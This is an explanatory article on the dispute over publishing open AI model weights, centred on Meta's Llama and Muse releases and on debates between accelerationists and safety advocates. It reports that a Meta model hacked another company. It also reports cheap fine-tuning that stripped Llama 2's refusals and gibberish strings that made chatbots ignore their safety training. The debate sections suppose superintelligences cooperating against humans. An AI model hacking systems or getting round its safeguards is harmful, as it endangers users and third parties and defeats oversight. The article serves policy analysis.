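# Open-weight AI models: safety measure or proliferation? The dispute between accelerationists and AI safety advocates

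## What open weights are and who disagrees about releasing them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training as the model processes enormous quantities of text. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to users. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it without the developer's involvement. Whether developers should keep publishing the weights of their most powerful models has been one of the main disputes in AI policy since 2023. The loudest defenders of publication are among the accelerationists, who want AI progress to speed up. Many of its critics are AI safety advocates, who believe that advanced AI could do catastrophic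 harm and that its development or release should therefore be constrained.

### What a release hands over, and what the developer gives up

Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect it, alter it and pass it on. Someone who runs it on their own machine or a rented one sends no data to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. Inspection has limits because the weights come with no explanation of what each one does. People mostly alter models by fine-tuning them, which means giving them a short extra round of training on new material, such as text in a language that the original training neglected. Other methods include quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model takes up less memory. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights for the federal government, found that such changes take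 far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and it expected the gap to widen.

The developer loses control to the same degree. If a company learns that a customer is using its closed model to plan a crime, it can shut the account. If it finds a flaw in the model's safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harm), it can fix the flaw on its own servers for everyone at once. It can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer. It may publish an improved version, but nobody has to switch to it. As NTIA notes, a hostile user can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model and then distribute the altered version. Deleting the files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, does not affect copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model in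 December 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls the traffic.

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos likens a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he says, and others let you take it home and do as you like. The comparison is fair but slightly overstates the contrast. Users of closed models also get round safeguards, with cleverly worded prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. The largest open-weight models are too big to run in most homes, so heavy users tend to rent space in commercial data centres, to which the authorities can send takedown requests.

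Both sides agree on the basic facts about open weights. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a statement in favour of open release. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that the original developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The two sides disagree about whether the benefits of release justify these risks.

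### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Many people call any model they can download "open source." The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a narrower definition for AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

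| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer keeps them | Anyone may download them | Anyone may download them |
| Training code | Secret | Usually secret | Public |
| Training data | Secret | Usually secret | Public, or described in detail |
| Can outsiders alter the model? | Only through the developer's interface, if at all | Yes | Yes, and they can retrace how it came about |
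| Can the developer monitor use or cut it off? | Yes | No | No |

Many arrangements fall between these types. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch what happens at each stage. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

Some supporters of openness think even the strict definition is too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that it lets developers withhold some training data, which he considers a neural network's source code. Others reply that distributing such enormous datasets may not be feasible, as the computer scientist Jeffrey Young reports in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (2026).

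The difference matters because defenders of open weights appeal to the record of open-source software. The 2026 statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), begins with the programmers of the 1980s whose shared code now supports most of the internet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, thinks that open-weight models benefit from this reputation while offering few of the advantages, since a programmer can read source code and change any line of it, but nobody can do that with a list of weights. The Open Source Initiative adds that without the code and data, auditors cannot repeat the training or find out where a bias entered. The benefits people expect from openness therefore depend a good deal on which kind they have, but the danger safety advocates fear depends on it much less, because the developer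 loses control once the weights are out, with or without the data (see the table's last row).

### The accelerationists and the safety advocates

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began as a half-serious joke. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 in a post that he later admitted was partly a provocation, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that had come to count AI among the gravest risks to humanity. In a March 2023 online discussion, preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said that he and a few other anonymous posters had bonded over their dislike of effective altruists, AI safety and, more broadly, "those that seek to control our lives". In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume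 Verdon, the founder of the AI hardware startup Extropic, as Fortune (2023) reported that month.

The movement's theory is stranger than its slogans. In July 2022 Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, started from physics: the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, life and intelligence are such arrangements, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that finds resources and puts them to use. For the case against central control he drew on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which he put as follows: the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. In symbols, with *w* for fitness,

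d*w̄*/d*t* ∝ Var(*w*).

Beff reasoned that regulators slow adaptation by suppressing variance. Fisher's result concerns heritable differences in a breeding population, and extending it to companies and technologies is an analogy. It also describes a population that survives while its weaker members fail, whereas safety advocates worry about a failure that would spread beyond whoever caused it.

The notes don't discuss model weights, but Beff's objection to top-down control extends easily to closed models, which let one company decide what everyone else may do with them. By April 2026 Verdon was debating concentrated power, open source and decentralization with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The podcast belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, who gave e/acc an audience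 among investors. Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 and named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, also supported e/acc.

Beff and his co-founder, who posts as Bayeslord, have both said they favour work on aligning AI with human welfare. The New Atlantis describes them as rejecting fear as the main guide to innovation.

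The safety advocates are the older camp. For decades they were a small research community around organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought them a wider audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Partly because laboratory heads signed it, accelerationists suspected that the safety cause served large companies that wanted the government to keep out competitors.

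### Why the quarrel settled on weights

Arguments about openness in AI predate 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to the safety movement, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, they imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and turn anyone who had it into a leading laboratory. Instead, training came to require vast computing power, and an outsider with a finished model can use it but not build its successor. The file of weights therefore became the thing worth publishing or guarding.

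On 24 February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA, including the weights, to researchers. The letter calling for a pause followed the next month, so the two camps began arguing publicly just as a large company's release had given them a specific case to disagree about.

Accelerationists and AI safety advocates disagree about how fast AI should advance, but a laboratory's pace depends on hundreds of choices about budgets, chips and tests, and outsiders see few of these. Publishing a model's weights is a single decision that everyone can see. Accelerationists generally favor it because thousands of people can then build on the model, while safety advocates generally oppose it because nobody can recall the weights. The question was also concrete enough for governments to investigate. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a report on widely available weights,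 which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) then wrote.

### Where the camps come apart

The division between accelerationists and safety advocates fits the most vocal people on each side but not many others. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, signed the 2026 statement alongside Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla, however, belongs to an older tradition of free software and has no stake in accelerationist theories of cosmic energy capture. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes language models with their training data and code so that outsiders can study them. Schneier wants real open source as part of a public alternative to corporate AI. The academics who wrote to NTIA about open models, including Rishi Bommasani, described both "tremendous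 benefits and risks".

Investors are divided too. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, agrees with accelerationists that openness brings the fastest progress. "But this is not basic science. This is the Manhattan Project", he wrote in a post quoted in IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*. People who argue this way fear that China will benefit from whatever Americans publish. IESE, a business school, points out that Khosla stops short of calling for the government to run AI development, as it ran the Manhattan Project. It adds that the licensing rules proposed by opponents of openness would favour large established companies.

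Companies are also hard to assign to one side. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and IT-Online lists it among the firms lobbying for more restrictions, but Xinhua lists it as a signatory of the statement in favour of open weights. CBS News also counts Google as a signatory. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign. It said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten calls this phrase ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

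Safety organizations have mostly stayed out of the dispute over open weights, although accelerationists tend to cast them as the force behind any ban. Alexander describes them as "quietly neutral" and knows of none that puts open weights at the centre of its campaigning, though he adds that he may not be fully up to date. A few have proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but they treat this as a side effect. This is one insider's impression, but he wrote it in August 2026, when the debate was most heated, and he would have had little reason to play down a campaign by his own friends.

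### Two disagreements in one

People on several sides of the debate use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, including closed models, search engines and open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA built its report on this idea, and commenters of almost every outlook supported it, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

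Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, or how much risk releasing a model's weights adds to what already exists. Two people who both want to prevent epidemics and cyberattacks may disagree about open weights only because one thinks a criminal could learn little from a model that he couldn't learn in a library. Evidence could in principle resolve their disagreement.

Other people value decentralization, which means spreading control over AI among many people and organizations, for its own sake. They may accept some added danger for it, as people accept some crime to protect privacy, and a better measurement of the danger may not change their minds. Someone who sees no special value in decentralization has little reason to accept even a small risk.

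Supporters of open weights often make two separate arguments in the same speech. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who was for years Meta's chief advocate of openness, holds that the risks of misuse are real but not much bigger than those of the open internet, an estimate of marginal risk. He also holds, as IESE reports, that society needs diverse AI models for the same reason it needs a diverse press, a claim that does not depend on the first.

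Alexander shows that the two can also conflict. He expects criminals to do serious damage with open-weight models and a ban to follow. Yet he thinks open weights could decide whether people in an economy that runs on AI live as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs". He thinks there are other ways to stay free, but they are fewer and harder, so he would let the defenders of open weights try.

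## Meta's Llama models, from the 2023 leak to the 2026 turn to closed models

Meta was for years the largest American company to publish the weights of its best language models. In 2026 it kept its new flagship model closed for six months, then released the weights of a version of it. Much of the argument about open weights developed around Meta's releases.

| Model | Date | Who could get the weights |
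|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Researchers whom Meta approved; anyone, after the leak |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence, with limits in the European Union |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody outside Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone, under a standard open-source licence |
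| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Anyone who accepts Meta's licence |

### The research release and the leak

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers only, under a non-commercial licence, and decided on applications case by case. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most standard tests, so a university laboratory could run a better model than the best commercial one of 2020 on a single graphics card. LLaMA was a raw model that continued whatever text a user typed, and Meta had not trained it to refuse anything.

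On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link for the model on the forum 4chan. Copies spread through file-sharing networks, and according to CyberScoop one person used Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to ask the company to add the link there. Meta sent copyright notices to some of the sites that hosted copies. In a statement to VICE, it did not deny the leak, but said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

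The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish disagreed. "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea", he tweeted, according to a Verge passage reproduced in Future Timeline's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. He told people to expect a flood of personalized spam and phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

Within about a week of the leak, Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Later in March, a group at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 sample instructions and answers that it had generated with one of OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed instructions much as OpenAI's commercial model did. The group soon took its public demonstration offline because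 it gave false answers and was expensive to run, but other people could repeat the method.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). Their main complaint was that Meta should have expected it. They argued that a company that gives a file to many researchers has to assume one of them will pass it on, yet Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk. They also found Meta's published safety information sparse compared with what OpenAI had released about GPT-4.

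As evidence, the senators reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone's son begging for money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA wrote it. They said LLaMA would also answer requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

They did not consider openness a mistake in itself, and granted that outsiders with the full model could do testing that closed systems don't allow, and that a few closed providers might come to dominate the market. But they judged that, at this stage of the technology, closed models were easier for developers to update and control when people abused them.

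The letter's examples only weakly support its conclusions. The pornographic deepfakes came from Stable Diffusion, another company's image generator, and the malware, phishing and fraud came from ChatGPT, a closed model. The only examples the senators cited against LLaMA itself were people who had automated their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's wrong answers. But three months is a short time for harm to come to light, and the senators presented most of their concern as a forecast.

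They asked Zuckerberg nine questions. The sixth, which later mattered most, was whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model was too capable to make public.

Supporters of open source took the letter as a warning to everyone who published models. In *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, called it a "nasty gram" and an example of the "politics of intimidation". He thought open source was an easy target because officials find it hard to control and sellers of closed software would like it to go away. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta planned to allow commercial use of the next LLaMA.

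### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. This time it did not vet applicants, and anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and build a business on them. Meta answered part of the senators' criticism by adding chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests and by publishing a long paper on the work. Meta reported that about 350 people had tried to get the model to produce unsafe responses before release.

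The licence had conditions that an open-source licence would not have. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. Few companies are that large, and most of them compete with Meta. The licence also barred anyone from using Llama 2's outputs to improve another company's language model, as Stanford had done with the outputs of OpenAI's model. An attached policy ruled out uses such as weapons development and warfare. The Open Source Initiative objected that month that a model with such restrictions was not open source, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* recalls, but Zuckerberg kept using the term.

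These conditions bound companies with lawyers and reputations. They could do little about a fraudster, who would not have read them.

### "Irreversible proliferation"

On the afternoon of 29 September 2023, Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause in AI development, led a protest outside Meta's building on Howard Street in San Francisco. The organizers wanted Meta to stop publishing model weights. In their notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), they accused it of "irreversible proliferation", borrowing a term from nuclear arms control. Elmore singled out Meta because, unlike the other leading laboratories, it had said it would keep releasing weights.

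She began by pointing out that anyone could train away Llama 2's refusals. With a weak model this might not matter much, but Meta intended to publish stronger ones. The organizers therefore asked Meta to change its policy before a dangerous model existed.

The protest organizers also called Meta's current models "fundamentally unsafe". A reader who took the risks seriously objected on an effective altruism forum that the models of 2023 were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones safety advocates feared. If the organizers blurred this, he wrote, the public would think they were complaining about chatbots that say offensive things. He advised them to say they were protesting the policy because of future models. That case is more defensible but harder to test, because nothing people did with Llama 2 could confirm or refute it.

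Meta kept its policy. It published Llama 3 in April 2024 and a much larger model three months later.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness, July 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, including a version with 405 billion parameters. Meta described that version as the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which remains the fullest statement of why Meta gave its models away.

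Zuckerberg expected AI to develop as operating systems had. In the early days of high-performance computing, large companies each built their own closed version of Unix. Linux, whose code anyone could change, was at first only cheaper, but it became more advanced and more secure because more people worked on it. The analogy assumes that outsiders improve a model as they improve code. Linux's programmers send their corrections back to a shared master copy, whereas people who fine-tuned Llama made thousands of separate variants, and Meta trained the next version itself.

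He told developers they could adapt Llama to their needs, keep their data on their own machines, and stop worrying that a supplier would change its model, prices or terms. He added that running the 405-billion-parameter version cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Few safety advocates disputed these claims.

On safety, he separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people could examine them. On misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of the same generation, governments and large institutions will be able to hold criminals in check because they can run many more copies. He also wanted people to judge a model by whether it helped with harm more than a search engine would, which is the marginal-risk test with a low-tech baseline. The argument about resources is more persuasive for spam filtering, where large companies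 do outspend spammers, than for an attack that has to succeed only once.

Some Americans wanted closed models so that China could not have them. Zuckerberg replied that China's spies were good and that the weights of a leading model would fit on a thumb drive. He argued that closing models would therefore leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with access to them, while start-ups and universities went without.

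He was just as open about Meta's own interests. Meta reaches its users largely through Apple's phones, and he complained that Apple's fees and rules had stopped Meta from building some of the products it wanted. He did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way, so it needed Llama to become an industry standard, with other companies writing tools and designing chips for it. Those companies would do so only if they could use Llama.

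He also argued that publishing the weights would do Meta little harm. Competition in AI was so close that any one model gave only a brief lead. Meta, unlike OpenAI, also did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away would not reduce its revenue. Lastly, he said Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, which suppliers then adopted and made more cheaply.

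Meta's executives still sounded certain about open models at the end of 2024. At a conference in December, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, called it "ridiculous" to imagine a world where companies "enclose AI and have an API for intelligence" (Hays 2024). An API lets programmers pay to use a model on its owner's servers.

### Llama and the Chinese military

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Several of them worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. In a paper from June they described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned to answer questions about military matters and help process intelligence.

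Meta answered that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its rules. It also said that a single outdated model was insignificant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Three days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, which required an exception to its ban on military uses.

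Critics of open weights had a documented case of a rival military using an American model against its developer's wishes, and Meta's licence had not prevented it. It was less clear how much the model had helped the Chinese army. The researchers had tuned it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and the claims about its quality were their own. There was no evidence that any unit had adopted it. Chinese companies such as Alibaba were by then publishing capable models, so the researchers could have started from one of those.

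In February 2025, Meta published a Frontier AI Framework, which in effect answered the senators' sixth question twenty months after they asked it. Meta committed not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack unless it could first reduce the risk.

### Llama 4 and the retreat of July 2025

Zuckerberg had predicted in July 2024 that the next year's models would be among the best in the industry. Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025 and disappointed many developers. Meta published two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a far larger third, Behemoth, which was still in training. It then emerged that Meta had sent a popular ranking site a version of Maverick tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The site's operators said publicly that this was not what they expected of a contributor. Meta also did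 not license the new models to companies based in the European Union.

Over the following months Meta spent heavily to hire researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short note, *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that would surpass people and that everyone would have for their own use. He wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

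The same day, on Meta's earnings call, an analyst asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed (Meta, 2025). He said that it had not particularly changed and that Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed. He then raised the concern that models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, so that publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors", and named safety as a second concern.

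Observers suspected that Meta's position had changed. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its openness, and a columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2025) saw a "critical pivot" away from a Llama strategy that had gone wrong. Zuckerberg's answer was accurate but incomplete. Meta had never published the systems that choose people's posts and advertisements, but a year earlier he had dismissed the worry about competitors because, he argued, no single model gave much of a lead. Now he put that worry first when he spoke to investors, while the public note mentioned only safety.

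### Closed Muse Spark, open Muse Glimmer

Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without public weights, so people could use it only through Meta. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* describes the period after the reorganization as a return to closed models by a company that had pioneered open ones.

Meta reversed course within four months. In July it signed the industry's statement in favour of open weights. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer with one graphics card. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence without Llama's restrictions. Zuckerberg also promised a version of the flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks.

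He explained his position in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words whose central idea is a balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he argued, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, they would use it to repair their systems. He thought the most dangerous possibility was that laboratories would train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

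The comparison with lawyers suits contests between equal sides. Zuckerberg did not insist on it for biological weapons, where he preferred to control physical materials and develop cures faster. He added that Meta should change its approach if harmful cases began to appear. Changing course later could work for a closed model, but it would come too late for published weights, because Meta could change only the models it had not yet released.

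In a few lines of the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new division was running. He didn't say that Meta had stopped for safety reasons. He gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each model against them, and he urged other companies to do the same.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese firms now led in open-weight models, with systems that rivalled the best American ones. Zuckerberg asked Washington for looser rules on training data so that American firms could catch up,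 and he defended distillation as the right to learn from anything one can observe. Meta had forbidden distillation in its Llama 2 licence, though it relaxed the ban with Llama 3.1.

The larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 42 billion for any one fragment of text, so it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Unlike Glimmer, it has Meta's own licence, which limits commercial use. Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework for severe risks. It published detailed results in the model card, a document that accompanies the weights, but promised the full evaluation report only "soon", so outside experts could not study that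 report until after the release had become irreversible.

### Which predictions came true

Ladish and the senators predicted spam, phishing, fraud and harassment. People did use Llama for things that closed providers would have stopped. In June 2023 The Washington Post described sexual role-play chatbots that hobbyists had built on LLaMA, some of which acted out violent scenes. But there is no good public measure of how much spam or fraud Llama added to what criminals were already doing with other tools.

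The lack of a measure is weak evidence either way, because a fraudster who runs Llama on his own computer leaves Meta no record of it. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media in the West for protests against the Chinese government. Its investigators believed that the tool ran on a Llama model. They learned of the tool because its developers had used ChatGPT, a closed model, to correct their code, and would have seen nothing if the developers had used Llama for that too.

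Two of the critics' predictions came true. Within a week, the weights had leaked beyond the people Meta had vetted, and later in 2023 Ladish and his colleagues showed that they could remove the refusals from Llama 2's chat models for less than $200. No Llama model has caused the catastrophic harm that Elmore predicted from a future model, but she had not claimed that it would happen by 2026. By adopting thresholds for withholding a model, Meta conceded that the danger she described is possible.

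The benefits are easier to document because people publicize them. Gerganov's llama.cpp outlived the model it was written for, and in 2026 Meta listed it among the programs that run Muse Spark Open. Researchers without a large company's budget got a capable model to study. In July 2023 a group led from Carnegie Mellon University used a descendant of LLaMA to find strings of gibberish that made it ignore its safety training, and some of them also worked on ChatGPT and other closed chatbots. The finding alerted safety researchers, and everyone else, to a weakness that closed developers had missed.

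Zuckerberg's larger predictions were less accurate. Meta announced in March 2025 that Llama models had been downloaded a billion times, but that count includes repeated and automatic downloads, so it does not show how many users Llama had. Llama did not become the Linux of AI. By August 2026 the leading open-weight models came from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Zuckerberg was asking the government to help American firms compete with them.

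### Principle or strategy

Meta stopped releasing its best model because the commercial reasons Zuckerberg gave in July 2024 depended on circumstances that later changed. He had said that Meta lost little by giving a model away because no model led for long, but by August 2026 he was calling even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". He had also said that Meta did not sell access to models, but by 2026 it offered an API for Muse and planned to let people bid for extra computing power.

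The return to open weights fits the same account. Glimmer is small, so Meta had little to lose by giving it away. Muse Spark Open is large, but its licence protects some of Meta's commercial interest, and it gives businesses an American alternative to the Chinese models that many had begun to use. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the August essay and none of "advertising", the business that brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for its models. With that income, Meta can afford to give models away when it sees an advantage.

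Zuckerberg has also argued fairly steadily in his writing for the principle that AI should reach as many people as possible and that no small group should decide how others use it. But Meta can meet the first half of that principle with a free app, which it controls and can change or withdraw. In 2024 he argued that developers needed the weights so that no supplier could change or withdraw the models they relied on. Two years later he treated open weights as one useful means among several.

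Accelerationists who counted on Meta as an ally were therefore relying on its business plans, which had shifted twice in little more than a year. The July 2025 change also did little to reassure safety advocates, because it applied only to future models and people kept downloading Llama 3.1.

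## What accelerationists and their opponents said to each other, 2023–2024

In the dispute over Llama, the senators, the protesters and Zuckerberg mostly addressed the public. Between August 2023 and March 2024, some of the best-known people on either side argued with each other directly, in three recorded debates and in quarrels on Twitter and Facebook. They spent much of that time on whether AI might wipe out humanity, but they also argued about who should hold powerful AI, and there they had to answer objections that they could have ignored in an essay.

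### George Hotz against Connor Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky

George Hotz, who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, was by 2023 running a start-up that wanted people to own the computers their AI ran on. He said he was not a member of e/acc but thought its position reasonable. In August 2023 he debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy had himself worked on open models. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 3*, the host introduced him as a founder of EleutherAI, the group that publishes open language models.

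Hotz feared that a small group would have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and he would not. He did not fear superintelligence itself. He said that a farmer rules his chickens because he is smarter than they are, and that if only trusted people could use powerful AI, everyone else would be the chickens. His remedy was open-source AI, including a model on his own computer that would protect him from spam and manipulation, because he expected the big companies' models to serve the companies.

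Leahy agreed that a small group might use AI to seize power, and he thought a sadist with a controllable superintelligence could be worse than extinction. But he didn't think anyone would manage to control such a system, because nobody knew how to make it take a person's side. He argued that spreading it widely would therefore produce many systems that pursued their own goals and ignored people. He asked whether Hotz could take the largest LLaMA model and make it impossible to trick. Hotz said no, but argued that this was a different problem, since a loyal model can still be fooled. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't help Hotz's plan much, because an assistant that scammers can trick can't reliably protect people from them.

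Leahy then asked Hotz what would happen if the two of them discovered a method for building a dangerously powerful AI in a basement and Hotz posted it on GitHub. Hotz said mostly good things would happen. He doubted that any single discovery would give more than a tenfold advantage, which he thought too little to upset the balance of power, and he said that if they kept the method secret, the government would come and take it. He conceded that some people who wanted to kill would get it too, but said that terrorists also plan bombings on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and he still considered Signal a great good. Leahy agreed about Signal, and said it followed that everything depended on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability held by everyone helps attackers or defenders more.

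Leahy tested this with an extreme case in which anyone could use kitchen tools to build a device that destroyed the universe. Hotz answered that humanity would then be doomed whatever it did. Leahy thought people might be able to agree not to build the device. Hotz said that only "some unbelievable degree of tyranny" could enforce such an agreement, and that he would rather die.

By then Hotz had accepted the worst possible assumption about risk and kept his conclusion, so the two were no longer arguing about a probability. Leahy had already asked him why, if he cared so much more about freedom than safety, he didn't live in Somalia, where the government was too weak to oppress him. Hotz admitted that he wasn't strong enough for that life, and added that America gave him a better chance of building his way out.

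Hotz and Leahy came closest to agreement on computing power. Leahy had proposed a temporary limit on the computation anyone could use to train a model. Hotz preferred to limit the share of the world's computing power that one organization could hold, perhaps to 20 per cent. Leahy called this sensible if everyone had equally good software and defenders could keep up with attackers. He doubted both, and guessed that more than a hundred organizations already had enough computing power to wreck the world if they found the right algorithm. Hotz's limit would prevent a monopoly but would not reduce the number of people who could do harm. Leahy's limit would reduce that number, but Hotz feared whoever would enforce it.

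Later that month Hotz met Yudkowsky on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Hotz's position depended on many AIs keeping one another in check. Yudkowsky compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and superintelligences to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons could outweigh a sun. He also expected the suns to work together. Hotz asked why machines should unite against humanity when humans fight wars against each other. He thought the machines would be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by betraying the other even though both would do better by cooperating. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way to trust each other. If he is right, it matters little who owns a superintelligence, because it will not stay on its owner's side, and this is why the two hardly discussed weights. They agreed that an international body with control over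 AI chips sounded terrifying, although Yudkowsky wanted one anyway.

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained with some justification that the debaters never dealt with their disagreements one at a time. Hotz kept returning to how fast AI would improve, while Yudkowsky kept saying that his conclusion did not depend on the speed.

### Yann LeCun against Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

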